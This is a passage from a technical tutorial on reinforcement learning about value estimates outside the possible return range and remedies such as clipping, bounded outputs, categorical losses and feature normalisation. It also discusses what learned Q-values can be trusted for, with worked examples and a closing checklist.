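Clipping replaces a target outside the limits L and U with the nearer limit. Andrychowicz and colleagues used it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a method for training robots to reach goals. The method learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the robot did reach as if it had been the goal. Each step without success gives a reward of −1 and success gives 0, so they clipped the targets to

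$$\left[-\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; 0\right]$$

With γ = 0.98, this interval runs from −50 to 0.

If the limits are correct, clipping never moves a target further from the true value, because the true value also lies between the limits. Clipping also prevents targets from growing indefinitely. However, it introduces a small bias near the limits. Suppose a position is certainly won, with a true value of 1, and its noisy targets are 0.9 and 1.1 equally often. Their average is correct, but clipping 1.1 to 1 lowers it to 0.95.

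Clipping the targets does not bound the network's output. In the two-state example, the estimates are *w* and 2*w*, and training updates only the first state. Suppose the states belong to a game with results of ±1, so we clip the target to between −1 and 1. If *w* starts at −0.1 and the step size is 0.1, its magnitude grows as before for 18 updates, after which the clipped target stays at −1. After 100 updates, the estimates are −1.00 and −2.00, compared with −1,149 and −2,298 without clipping. The growth has stopped, but the second estimate is still outside the possible range. The first estimate is in range but wrong, because it rates a position worth 0 as a certain loss.

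Kubo and colleagues build each target from five rewards predicted by a model, followed by an estimate from the target critics. They clip only the estimate, using the percentile-based limits described earlier, which they smooth with a moving average. Their discount factor is 0.995, so the limits are 200 times the percentiles.

An actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and clipping the estimate can remove that slope. Suppose the upper limit is 200 and the critic gives 230 for one action and 260 for a slightly stronger one. Clipping turns both into 200, so the slope is zero and the actor has no direction to follow. Leaving the critic unclipped while training the actor avoids this, but the actor may then move towards actions whose estimated values are impossible.

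Kubo and colleagues justify clipping with an experiment on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They trained an older model-based method for 50,000 steps and plotted its rewards and targets every 10,000 steps. The rewards contained only a few outliers, while the targets at 30,000 and 50,000 steps included extreme values. Kubo and colleagues don't report a comparison of their own method with and without clipping.

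Another experiment in the same paper suggests a weakness. Removing LayerNorm from the model that predicts states and rewards made the critic's loss diverge, even though the rest of the method was unchanged. One possible reason is that the limits come from predicted rewards, so a failing model can widen the interval that is supposed to contain its errors.

Chen and colleagues, who described the loop that positive rewards can start, calculate an upper limit from the agent's own play. They follow the greedy policy to the end of an episode, compute the discounted return from each step, and take the largest:

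$$B = \max_t G_t$$

For example, if an episode's rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, the returns from the five steps are 1.56, 1.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The limit is the largest of these, 1.73, while the general formula, r/(1 − γ), allows values up to 10. The lower limit could stop the loop long before the estimates reach 10.

However, B measures what the current policy achieved, and a better policy may achieve more. If the best possible return in this game is 4, a limit of 1.73 lowers targets that were correct until the agent improves. Chen and colleagues derive the limit by assuming that the estimates already satisfy the Bellman equation along the episode, but inflated estimates don't. The limit is also only an upper one, so it doesn't correct estimates that are too low. It must be computed from the same rewards as the targets. Chen and colleagues' replay memory stores only the sign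 of each reward, so a limit computed from full game scores would usually be too high to have any effect.

Their complete method had the highest median score among 12 methods on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience. We can't attribute this result to the limit, because their published ablations test other parts of the method. One of those parts is the rule that leaves the action just taken out of the maximum after a positive reward. The rule clearly helped in Alien but made little difference in three other games, and sometimes the agent did slightly better without it.

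### Outputs that cannot leave the interval

We can also change the network so that no output is ever outside the interval, as the Othello and Hex programs did. A scaled sigmoid function turns any number *z* from the last layer into

$$Q = L + \frac{U-L}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which always lies between L and U. The tanh function has the same shape and works in the same way. The guarantee covers unseen and illegal actions as well, and if L and U pass the one-step check, every target is also in range.

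The disadvantage is that the gradient almost disappears near the limits. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to *z* is

$$-(y-Q)\,\frac{(Q-L)(U-Q)}{U-L}$$

Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, the network outputs −0.99, and the target is 0.5. The error is 1.49, but the gradient multiplies it by 0.01 × 1.99/2 = 0.00995, which leaves a magnitude of only 0.015. If each update changes *z* directly with a step size of 0.1, the estimate needs about 740 updates to rise from −0.99 to 0, compared with 11 for a linear output.

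A mistaken estimate near a limit can last for a long time because the sigmoid's slope is small there. Training on lost games, whose target is −1, also keeps enlarging the weights, because the sigmoid reaches −1 only if *z* goes to minus infinity. We can avoid much of this by making the interval slightly wider than the return range. With limits of −1.25 and 1.25, the output reaches −1 at *z* = −2.2, where its slope is still 0.225, but estimates can then go up to 0.25 beyond the possible returns.

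An interval that is far too wide has the opposite effect. With bounds of −100 and 100 in a game whose true values are near 0, the output changes by 50 per unit of *z*. The fraction of the error that one update removes is proportional to the square of this slope, so it is 2,500 times as large as with a linear output. A step size that worked with the linear output may now make estimates overshoot the target.

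Categorical methods keep the interval but change the loss. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51, a version of DQN that predicts a probability for each of 51 fixed returns instead of a single number. If these returns are v₁ to v₅₁ and their predicted probabilities are p₁ to p₅₁, the Q-estimate is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{51} p_i\,v_i$$

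A weighted average can't be below the smallest *v* or above the largest. To build a target, C51 multiplies each fixed return by γ, adds the reward, and splits the result's probability between the two nearest fixed returns. If the result is outside the range, all its probability goes to the nearest end value. C51 then trains the network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

A case with only two fixed returns, −1 and 1, shows the advantage. The Q-estimate is then the same sigmoid function as before, so only the loss differs. An estimate of −0.99 gives the return of 1 a probability of 0.005, and a target of 0.5 gives it a probability of 0.75. The cross-entropy gradient is the difference between these probabilities, 0.745, which is about 50 times the squared-error gradient. With cross-entropy, the estimate rises to 0 in about 92 updates instead of 740.

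The interval must contain all the possible returns, not only their averages. C51's Atari agents used an interval of −10 to 10. Suppose one action leads to a return of 4 or 14 with equal probability, and another always leads to a return of 8. The first action is better because its true value is 9. But the network can only represent the 14 as a 10, so it learns a value of 7 and the agent chooses the second action. If two actions are worth 12 and 15, both estimates approach 10 and no longer show which action is better.

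If the interval is too wide, it allows impossible estimates. For example, if a network for a board game uses 51 fixed returns from −100 to 100, neighbouring values are 4 apart, and an estimate of −7 is possible again.

Farebrother and colleagues applied the same kind of loss to ordinary Q-values in *Stop Regressing* (2024). They turn each numerical target into a histogram by spreading it over neighbouring values with a bell-shaped curve, then train with cross-entropy. They report better scores and better use of large networks in several settings, including Atari, robot manipulation and chess. The histogram needs to extend somewhat past the return range to fit the curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.03 and the histogram ends at 1, half of the curve for a target of 1 is cut off, and the rest averages about 0.976.

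### Controlling the scale

Some methods make large values easier to learn without setting a limit. Pop-Art, from van Hasselt and colleagues' *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The network learns a normalised value *n*, and the program converts it to Q = σ*n* + μ. Changing μ and σ would normally change every prediction at once. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights *w* and constant *b* at the same moment:

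$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

For example, if μ goes from 0 to 50 and σ from 1 to 20, an output of 60 becomes a normalised value of 0.5, which still converts back to 20 × 0.5 + 50 = 60. This lets one step size work for tasks with very different rewards.

Pop-Art doesn't use the return range, however. It computes its statistics from the targets, which contain the network's own estimates. If the estimates grow, σ grows too, and the same change in *n* then produces a larger change in Q. Adam's nearly constant steps limit how fast an ordinary output can grow, and Pop-Art could remove that limit.

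Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, start from a different observation. The actions in a state often have similar values, and these may be far from the values near zero that a new network predicts. A standard network has to learn the common part separately for each action. Their mean-expansion layer takes *n* numbers z₁ to z<sub>n</sub> from the network and adds *k* times their mean to each:

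$$Q_i = z_i + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j$$

*k* is normally set to *n*. For three actions worth −40, −41 and −42, the network then only has to produce −9.25, −10.25 and −11.25. The layer adds no weights, and the network can still represent the same values. Dueling networks, an older method with the same purpose, use a separate branch with extra weights to learn the part of the value that all actions share.

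The change affects every update. If we apply the formula to a table and set *k* = *n*, an update that would have moved one estimate by *d* now moves it by (*n* + 3)*d* and every other estimate in that state by (*n* + 2)*d*. With 18 actions, these factors are 21 and 20. The estimate for an action the agent never tries therefore moves almost exactly with the others and is less likely to be left far below them. But a single disastrous move also lowers the estimates for good moves until further updates separate them. With a step size of 0.1, the trained estimate moves 2.1 times the distance to its target, so repeating the update makes the error grow. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend *k* = 1 when there are very many actions, because large values of *k* are numerically unstable.

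In tests on 57 Atari games, the layer improved the overall scores of DQN and of a method that predicts whole distributions of returns. Nagarajan and colleagues also report much less overestimation with DQN, probably because the layer makes the actions share more of their learning. Taking the maximum over actions inflates estimates only when the errors differ between actions. The layer makes impossible values less likely but can't rule them out, because the outputs are still unbounded.

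### Normalising the features

Let φ be the list of features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let *w* be the weights that the last layer applies to them. If we ignore the added constant, the estimate is the product w · φ. This equals the length of *w* times the length of φ times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

$$|Q(s,a)| \;=\; |w\cdot\varphi(s,a)| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\varphi(s,a)\rVert$$

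In an ordinary network, φ can become arbitrarily long, particularly for inputs far from the data. If we divide φ by its length before the last layer, its length is always 1 and the bound becomes |Q| ≤ ‖w‖ for every state and action, whether or not they are in the data. Estimates can then no longer fall linearly to minus infinity as the action moves away from the data.

LayerNorm gives a looser bound. Without its optional learned scales, it makes the average squared feature 1, so the feature vector of a 256-unit layer has length 16 and |Q| is at most 16‖w‖. Learned scales can raise this bound.

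Neither bound matches the range of possible returns. To predict a value of 100, the network with normalised features needs a weight vector *w* of length at least 100, and the bound then also allows −100, even if the task has no negative rewards. The bound also moves whenever training changes *w*.

Normalisation helps more directly by weakening the feedback from bootstrapping. If we train only the last layer on one transition, each update multiplies the gap between estimate and target by 1 + α(γ cos θ − 1), from the earlier formula, where θ is the angle between the two states' features. Since γ cos θ is always below 1, the gap shrinks for any reasonable step size. In the two-state example, dividing the features 1 and 2 by their lengths turns both into 1, so the two estimates become equal and *w* slowly returns to 0.

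Even with normalised features, updates from several transitions can combine to make the estimates grow in magnitude. Suppose two states have feature vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and both lead with a reward of 0 to a state with feature vector (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1. If the weights are (−0.1, 0), the first two estimates are −0.05, the third is −0.1, and the targets are about −0.1. Training on both transitions together pulls the second weight equally in opposite directions, so it stays at 0. The first weight moves further below zero with each update, and so do the estimates, as in the two-state example.

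### Too many updates on too little data

Hussing and colleagues propose dividing the features by their length in agents that make many updates per step of experience. Earlier research concluded that such agents overfit their first experiences and then lose the ability to learn. Hussing and colleagues tested this explanation on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random samples, trained soft actor-critic on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, and then let normal training continue.

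The critic's average estimate for the samples it had trained on began at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this, because an overfitted critic would have accurate values for those samples. Agents with more early updates had larger estimates and lower scores. Most could still learn afterwards, but only after a long time, because new data first had to correct the inflated values. In the worst cases, the network's features also became so similar that the agent sometimes did not recover.

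To test whether unseen actions started the growth in Q-values, researchers added a term to the actor's loss that kept its actions close to the recorded ones. The estimates grew much less, which supports the idea, although some growth remained. They don't recommend this term as a general remedy, because an agent that must imitate its old actions can't explore properly.

Hussing and colleagues also replaced the optimiser during the early updates, in networks with a smoother activation function than ReLU. With plain gradient descent and momentum, the growth almost disappeared. With RMSProp, which drops Adam's momentum but still divides each gradient by its recent size, the growth was even larger than with Adam. This suggests that the division does more harm than the momentum. They call the evidence preliminary, and they also found that learning could be extremely slow without a modern optimiser.

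Two standard forms of regularisation, weight decay (which shrinks all weights towards zero) and dropout (which switches off random units during training), reduced the growth but did not prevent it. Both need tuning for each task. In the smoother networks, weight decay produced Q-values that were smaller than the returns the agent received.

With normalised features, the average estimate stayed at the right level through 100,000 early updates, and the agent started learning immediately afterwards. Hussing and colleagues checked the level against the episode score. Episodes last 1,000 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a discounted return covers the equivalent of 100 steps, so the average Q-value should be about a tenth of the episode score. This check works for any task with long episodes and steady rewards, but it tests only the average, so individual estimates could still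 have been out of range.

During ordinary training on a simulated humanoid, with 32 updates per step, estimates also exploded at unpredictable times. The critics had hidden layers of only 256 units, so a small network doesn't guarantee stability.

On 15 simulated control tasks, networks with normalised features clearly outperformed the standard network at both 8 and 32 updates per step. The usual alternative is to reset the networks periodically and retrain them from the replay memory. Normalisation with 8 updates per step scored about as well on average as resetting with 32. On the tasks with a dog, resetting alone did no better than random actions, because a new network learns nothing useful from data that contain almost no reward. The normalised agent performed well on those tasks with one update per step.

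Even with normalisation, scores fell slightly when the number of updates rose from 8 to 32, and resetting only the actor recovered much of the loss. On a hopping task, normalisation worked best with a single critic instead of the usual lower estimate from two. Once the growth was under control, taking the lower estimate seems to have made the values too pessimistic for the agent to explore. This isn't a general rule, because a single critic was unstable on other tasks. Normalisation can also enlarge gradients, because dividing a feature vector by its length magnifies small changes when that length is very small, but this caused no trouble in the experiments.

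Chen and colleagues reset a layer only when the ratio of its largest absolute weight to its 99th-percentile absolute weight passes a threshold. This clearly improved the score in only one of four Atari games. They suggest that a reset can also destroy useful things the layer has learned.

### Larger critics

Bu and colleagues used unusually wide critics when they found that LayerNorm prevented failures but left estimates far out of range. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a broader comparison, testing six critic architectures on running tasks with a simulated dog and humanoid. At the default size of about 3 million parameters, LayerNorm made the largest difference of any architectural element.

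Among larger critics, the best results came from networks that keep only a fixed share of their connections and change which ones they keep during training. The study concludes that neither a better architecture nor a better training procedure is enough by itself to make large critics work. These comparisons measure scores, so a large normalised critic that performs well may still produce impossible values.

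### In range and still wrong

In position C of the invented board game from the section on measurement, the estimates were 1.04 for a good move and 2.19 for a nearly worthless one. If we clip both to the interval from −1 to 1, they become equal, and the program may choose either move. A sigmoid output would keep them different, perhaps at 0.90 and 0.98, but the program would still choose the worse move. Both estimates would also be in range, so a range check would no longer give a warning.

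If we use a bound, we should therefore record how often it takes effect. For clipping, we should record the share of targets it changes and their values before clipping. For a bounded output, we should record the share of estimates very close to a limit in positions that are not yet decided. A share that stays high means the original cause is still active. Even if the share is zero, we need sampled returns to check that the actions are in the right order, because a bound contains no information about which action is better.

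## What a learned value estimate can be trusted for

A network's Q-estimates can be good enough for choosing actions and still be useless for comparisons and forecasts. To choose an action, we only need the best action in the current state to have the highest estimate. To decide which of two positions or policies is better, we also need their estimates to be on the same scale. To read an estimate as a forecast, such as a 60% chance of winning, we need the number itself to be right.

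### Ranking and magnitude

Suppose a board game has results of ±1 and a position offers three moves:

| Estimates | Move A | Move B | Move C | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.40 | A |
| All lowered by 7 | −6.40 | −6.45 | −7.40 | A |
| All multiplied by 10 | 6.00 | 5.50 | −4.00 | A |
| Only B raised, by 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.40 | B |

In the second and third rows, every estimate is outside the range of possible returns, but the agent still picks the best move. In the last row, every estimate is within that range and only one is wrong, by 0.06, yet the agent picks a worse move. Shifting the estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount doesn't affect the agent's choice, even if the amount differs between states.

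Scale does matter if the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e<sup>Q/α</sup>, as soft actor-critic does. With α = 0.1, the agent picks move A 62% of the time under the true values. Multiplying those values by 10 raises this to more than 99%, so the agent hardly explores. Adding the same constant to every value still doesn't change the probabilities.

The action gap is the difference between the true values of the best action, A, and the second-best, B, which here is 0.05. The agent wrongly chooses B if the error in B's estimate exceeds the error in A's by more than this gap. If no error is larger than ε, the agent chooses correctly whenever the gap is larger than 2ε. Chen and colleagues point out that when gaps are small, errors that average zero can still change the agent's choices, and therefore the data it collects.

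*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that when the gap between two actions' true values is small, an agent is more likely to pick the worse action but loses less by doing so. Suppose the value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a gap of 0.02, the agent picks the worse action 44% of the time and loses about 0.009 on average. With a gap of 0.3, it picks the worse action only 1.7% of the time and loses about 0.005 on average. The average loss is largest, at about 0.024, when the gap is about 0.1.

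Some methods deliberately widen the gaps between the Q-values of different actions. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does this by changing the Bellman update while keeping the best action the same, and reports that one simple change significantly improves performance. The resulting estimates are better for choosing actions but worse for predicting returns, because the gaps between them are wider than those between the true Q-values.

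### What an impossible value proves

A Q-value outside the range of possible returns has an error at least as large as its distance from that range. For example, if the lowest possible return is −1, an estimate of −7 is off by at least 6. This minimum error applies only to that state and action, and it doesn't show that the policy is bad.

*Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina, 2020) tested the DQN in Stable Baselines, a widely used software library, on two tasks small enough that every optimal Q-value can be calculated exactly. In one of them, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent arrives. Four squares are holes, which trap the agent forever with no reward. All true values therefore lie between 0 and 100.

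After 350,000 iterations, some estimates were outside the range of possible returns. One action in a hole had an estimate of −6.9, and one at the goal had 101.1. Neither error matters, because the agent can't leave those squares. In all 11 squares where the choice of action could matter, the action with the highest estimate was optimal. The largest error in the table was in an estimate inside the range, 38.0 for an action worth 20.1. It didn't change the choice either, because the best action in that square had an estimate of 40.6.

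The other task, TrafficLight, has two queues of up to five cars each. At every step the agent keeps the light as it is or switches it to the next phase, and the reward is minus the sum of the squared queue lengths. Rewards lie between −50 and 0, so with γ = 0.99 the returns lie between −5,000 and 0. Andrews and colleagues list the estimates for 16 states after a million iterations. All are inside this range, but all are too high, by 35 to 663.

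The agent still chose correctly in 14 of the 16 states, because much of the error was common to both actions. In the other two, it ranked the actions wrongly. When one car was waiting at a red light and the other road was empty, it valued leaving the light unchanged 402 higher than switching it, although switching was better by 7.

Andrews and colleagues attribute the small gaps to how easily mistakes in TrafficLight can be undone. An agent that fails to switch can switch at the next step, and one that switches wrongly can return to the earlier phase within three steps. In FrozenLake, stepping into a hole is permanent, so bad actions have much lower values and a rough estimate is enough to avoid them. They also found that the errors in TrafficLight had stopped shrinking by the end of training, so more iterations were unlikely to help.

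An estimate inside the range of possible returns can have a larger error than one outside it. Exzone reported that the Othello network often gave values of 0.1 or even 0.5 to legal moves that led to a loss. If the loss was certain, the true value was about −1, so an estimate of 0.5 was wrong by about 1.5, while an estimate of 1.04 for a certain win is wrong by only 0.04. When only one legal move is left, an overestimate can't affect the agent's choice, but it raises the target for the previous move, where the agent may still have had a way to avoid losing.

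### The most that errors can cost

Let ε be the largest absolute error of any estimate. Let *a*\* be the best action in a state and *b* the one with the highest estimate. Since *b*'s estimate is at least as high as *a*\*'s, the loss from choosing *b* is limited:

$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,b)\;\le\;\big[Q^*(s,a^*)-Q(s,a^*)\big]+\big[Q(s,b)-Q^*(s,b)\big]\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

The first bracket is how much the network underestimates the best action, and the second is how much it overestimates the chosen one. The agent can lose up to 2ε again at every later step, so its total loss is at most

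$$2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)\;=\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Small errors in a value estimate can't make the greedy policy arbitrarily bad. Singh and Yee (1994) credit this result to Bertsekas in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, where they tighten his bound slightly and extend it to Q-learning. The online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* contain a short proof of the Q-value version.

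With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε. In a game with results of ±1, an error of ε = 0.01 makes the bound 2, the difference between a certain win and a certain loss. If the agent makes at most 30 moves, stopping the sum after 30 terms lowers the bound to about 52ε, but even that is uninformative once ε reaches 0.04. A single estimate of −7 makes ε at least 6 and the 200ε bound at least 1,200.

The bound is usually so loose because it assumes the worst possible mistake at every step and counts errors that don't affect any choice. If the −7 belongs to a bad move that the agent never chooses, it appears in neither bracket and doesn't lower the agent's return.

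In some tasks, however, the agent can lose nearly this much. Suppose there is one state and two actions, both of which lead back to it. One gives a reward of 0.02 and the other gives nothing. With γ = 0.99, the true values are 2 and 1.98. If the network estimates 1.989 and 1.991, both errors are only 0.011, but the agent always picks the action without a reward. It gets 0 instead of 2, a loss close to the bound of 2.2. A small action gap is therefore safe to ignore only if the agent doesn't keep repeating the same mistake.

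Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* explains why agents often play almost optimally while their estimates are still far off. The loss relative to optimal play is at most proportional to ε<sup>1+ζ</sup>, where ε is the largest error in the estimates and ζ is larger if small action gaps are rarer. If ζ is 1, halving ε divides the bound by four instead of two. To use this result, we need to know how often small gaps occur among the true values, and in a large task we can only estimate that frequency.

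### Impossible values and game scores

In their large Atari experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues also compared each run's highest absolute Q-value with its score, taking the median of both over the 57 games. Runs whose values stayed within the limit of 100 more often had high scores, and many runs that exceeded it had low ones. Some Q-learning runs had values around 1,000 but still scored reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the actions was roughly preserved in these runs. They inferred this from the scores and didn't compare the rankings with sampled returns.

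The correlation doesn't show how much the impossible values contributed to the poor play, because the runs also differed in their settings, which can affect scores in other ways. Ten-step returns, for example, kept more runs within the limit, but they also carry information about a reward back to earlier moves faster than one-step returns do.

Settings that often lead to impossible values can also produce good scores. The best combination overall used ordinary Q-learning, the target most prone to soft divergence, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling from the replay memory. We should therefore test how well a run plays before we discard it because its values exceed the limit.

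### Why a small Bellman error proves little

The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and its expected target, computed from the network's own current estimates. It is a tempting measure of accuracy because we can calculate it from stored transitions, but errors that an estimate and its target share mostly cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average absolute Bellman error over the states the policy visits is *B*, then

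$$\frac{B}{1+\gamma}\;\le\;\text{average absolute value error}\;\le\;\frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and *B* = 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

One experiment tested how misleading the Bellman error is in practice by estimating the values of a fixed expert policy for five simulated robots, using data from noisier versions of that policy. It compared Bellman residual minimisation, which adjusts both the estimate and the target to bring them together, with fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the target fixed during each update, as a DQN with a target network does.

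| HalfCheetah data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, relative to average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise (0.1) | Residual minimisation | 2.02 | 36% |
| Low noise (0.1) | Fitted Q-evaluation | 1,376 | 13% |
| High noise (0.5) | Residual minimisation | 0.09 | 50% |
| High noise (0.5) | Fitted Q-evaluation | 144 | 25% |

In all 25 combinations of robot and noise level, fitted Q-evaluation had a larger Bellman error than residual minimisation but more accurate values, so choosing the critic with the smaller Bellman error would always have selected the less accurate one. Noisy data lack many of the transitions that the expert policy would produce. Residual minimisation can then make the Bellman error almost zero by adjusting estimates that can't be checked against any recorded transition.

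The Bellman error is more useful within a single method. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, among critics trained by the same algorithm, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error on data from the policy itself. We can therefore use it to compare versions of one critic on fresh data, but not to compare different methods or to show that any critic is accurate.

### Comparing states and policies

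An agent can choose well in each state even if its values for different states are not comparable. In TrafficLight, one state has one car waiting at a red light and another has two cars at a green light, with the other road empty in both. The optimal value of the second state is 21 higher than that of the first, but the network's value for the first state was 154 higher.

Such errors would cause mistakes in a program that looks ahead by comparing the positions its moves lead to. The method in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) chooses actions this way. It predicts the next state for each action and compares the learned values of those states, so even choosing an action requires the values of different states to be on a common scale. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case in which errors in the scores used to rank the actions cause a lasting loss.

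Critics used to train language models can also give values that are all within the possible range but fail to separate a good step from a mistake. In PPO, a common training method, the critic estimates the expected final reward from each partial answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the true value is the probability of success, which researchers can measure by having the model complete the same partial answer many times. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses such measurements and reports that the critic's values within an answer become too similar.

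*TPPO* (2026) explains what happens if the critic's values change in the wrong direction. Suppose the measured chance of success rises from 40% to 70% between two points in an answer, but the critic's value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. In the simplest version of PPO, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value, and it determines how strongly training reinforces a step. If the answer is correct and the reward is 1, the critic's values give advantages of 0.4 and 0.5, while the measured probabilities give 0.6 and 0.3. The critic therefore gives the later step the larger advantage when the earlier step should have it, even though both of its values are within the range of possible returns.

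The design of the critic also affects its accuracy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained critics that generate text to produce a value and critics that output a number directly, both on the same fixed value function, until they stopped improving. The critics that generate text benefited more from larger models. Using the average reward of eight answers as the value of every partial answer was a poor approximation.

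Comparing policies by their predicted values is riskier than comparing states, particularly offline, where we can't run the policies to check. If we pick the policy with the highest prediction, we tend to pick one with a large positive error, for the same reason that the maximum in a Q-learning target is too high. Suppose 20 policies are all worth 0.5 and their predictions have independent errors uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest prediction will be about 0.18 too high on average.

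Predictions from different training methods are not on the same scale. CQL lowers its values by design, while ordinary critics trained on the same recorded data can overestimate by millions or more, so the highest prediction may come from the critic with the worst errors. Evaluating all the candidate policies with one separate method, such as fitted Q-evaluation, is better, using the same data and settings for each. Small differences between the resulting estimates are still weak evidence that one policy is better, because in the robot experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, the average error of fitted Q-evaluation on noisy data was between 3% and 40% of the average true value.

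The Bellman error doesn't solve this problem. Fujimoto and colleagues cite several studies of offline model selection in which the closely related error on single transitions poorly predicted how well a policy performed. In one of these studies, Irpan and colleagues instead rank policies with a classifier that learns to separate actions after which success is still possible from those that make failure certain. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) point out that this method's theoretical guarantee becomes empty in long, dangerous tasks with a high degree of randomness, and that the experiments covered only robot tasks and Pong.

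### Reading a value as a probability

A Q-value is a simple function of a probability only if the return depends solely on the outcome. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.75 could mean a certain win on the agent's thirtieth move or an 87.5% chance of winning immediately, with a loss otherwise. We therefore need either γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, or a separately learned probability.

Fatemi and colleagues set up their rewards this way to identify dangerous treatments in intensive care. They used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Every four hours, doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure medication. The reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1, so all true values lie between −1 and 0.

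If *Q* is the optimal value of a treatment, −*Q* is the probability of death after that treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. A value of −1 means that death is unavoidable. Fatemi and colleagues derive a safety rule that a policy's probability of choosing a treatment should be at most 1 + *Q*. For example, a policy should choose a treatment with a value of −0.8 at most 20% of the time.

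Impossible values make this rule meaningless. An estimate of 0.2 would allow a probability of up to 120%, and an estimate of −1.3 would require a negative one. The network can produce both because its output layer is linear. Fatemi and colleagues suggest clipping the values to the range from −1 to 0, which satisfies one of the conditions in their proof but doesn't make the values accurate. Clipping changes the estimate of −1.3 to −1, which would mean certain death if read as a probability.

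The researchers didn't treat the network's outputs as exact probabilities. They raised a red flag when a value fell below −0.25, rather than when it was close to −1, because this threshold gave the fewest false positives and false negatives. To assess a patient's overall condition, they used the median value across the 25 treatments instead of the maximum, which avoided extreme errors from treatments with little data. A second network, which estimated the chance of recovery, had its own threshold.

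The training data are another reason not to read −0.25 as a 25% risk. Deaths were rare, so each batch of 64 transitions included two extra ones that ended in death. Suppose one patient in ten dies right after a certain treatment in a certain condition, and training uses each death five times as often as each survival. The average target is then −5/14, or about −0.36, instead of −0.1. Overestimation has the opposite effect because it moves values towards 0. Fatemi and colleagues expect it to cause more missed warnings and fewer false alarms. We can't tell which effect is larger without further tests.

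The flags partly separated patients who died from those who survived. The method flagged more than 12% of treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. This is evidence that low values indicate danger, but it doesn't show that the values equal the probability of death. Normally we could test whether they do by grouping patients with similar values and comparing those values with the share who died. But the optimal value assumes the best possible care after the treatment, and the records contain only the care that patients received. A group's death rate could be higher than its values imply because the values are wrong or because the later care was not optimal.

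Fatemi and colleagues didn't test the method on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review its warnings. They say the method should never be the only basis for excluding a patient or a treatment, and that even a red flag doesn't prove death is unavoidable.

### A checklist for each use

Before using the estimates to choose actions:

- Confirm that the program excludes illegal actions and that no legal action ranks first because of an impossible estimate.
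- In a sample of states, force the agent to take each of its two or three highest-rated actions, then compare the average returns. The order should match the estimates wherever the difference is large enough to matter.
- Include a few actions with very low estimates, since the agent may have abandoned a good one.
- Check whether the agent repeats the same small mistake at many steps.

Before comparing states or policies:

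- Use the same rewards, discount factor, penalties and evaluation method for everything in the comparison.
- Measure the errors separately for each group of states or each policy. A shared error cancels in the comparison, but a different error in each group doesn't.
- Accept a difference only if it is clearly larger than the remaining errors.
- After picking the best of several policies, estimate its value again with data that played no part in the choice. If it is safe to run the policy, use its actual returns.

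Before reading an estimate as a forecast or a probability:

- State which policy the forecast assumes, and check that someone will actually follow it.
- For a probability, check that γ is 1, that the only reward is for the outcome, and that training didn't sample some outcomes more often than they occur.
- Check the values before any clipping, and find the cause if many are outside the range.
- Group new episodes by their estimates and compare each group's average estimate with its average return. If we can't observe returns under the assumed policy, we should use the estimate only as a warning signal and test how often its warnings are right.
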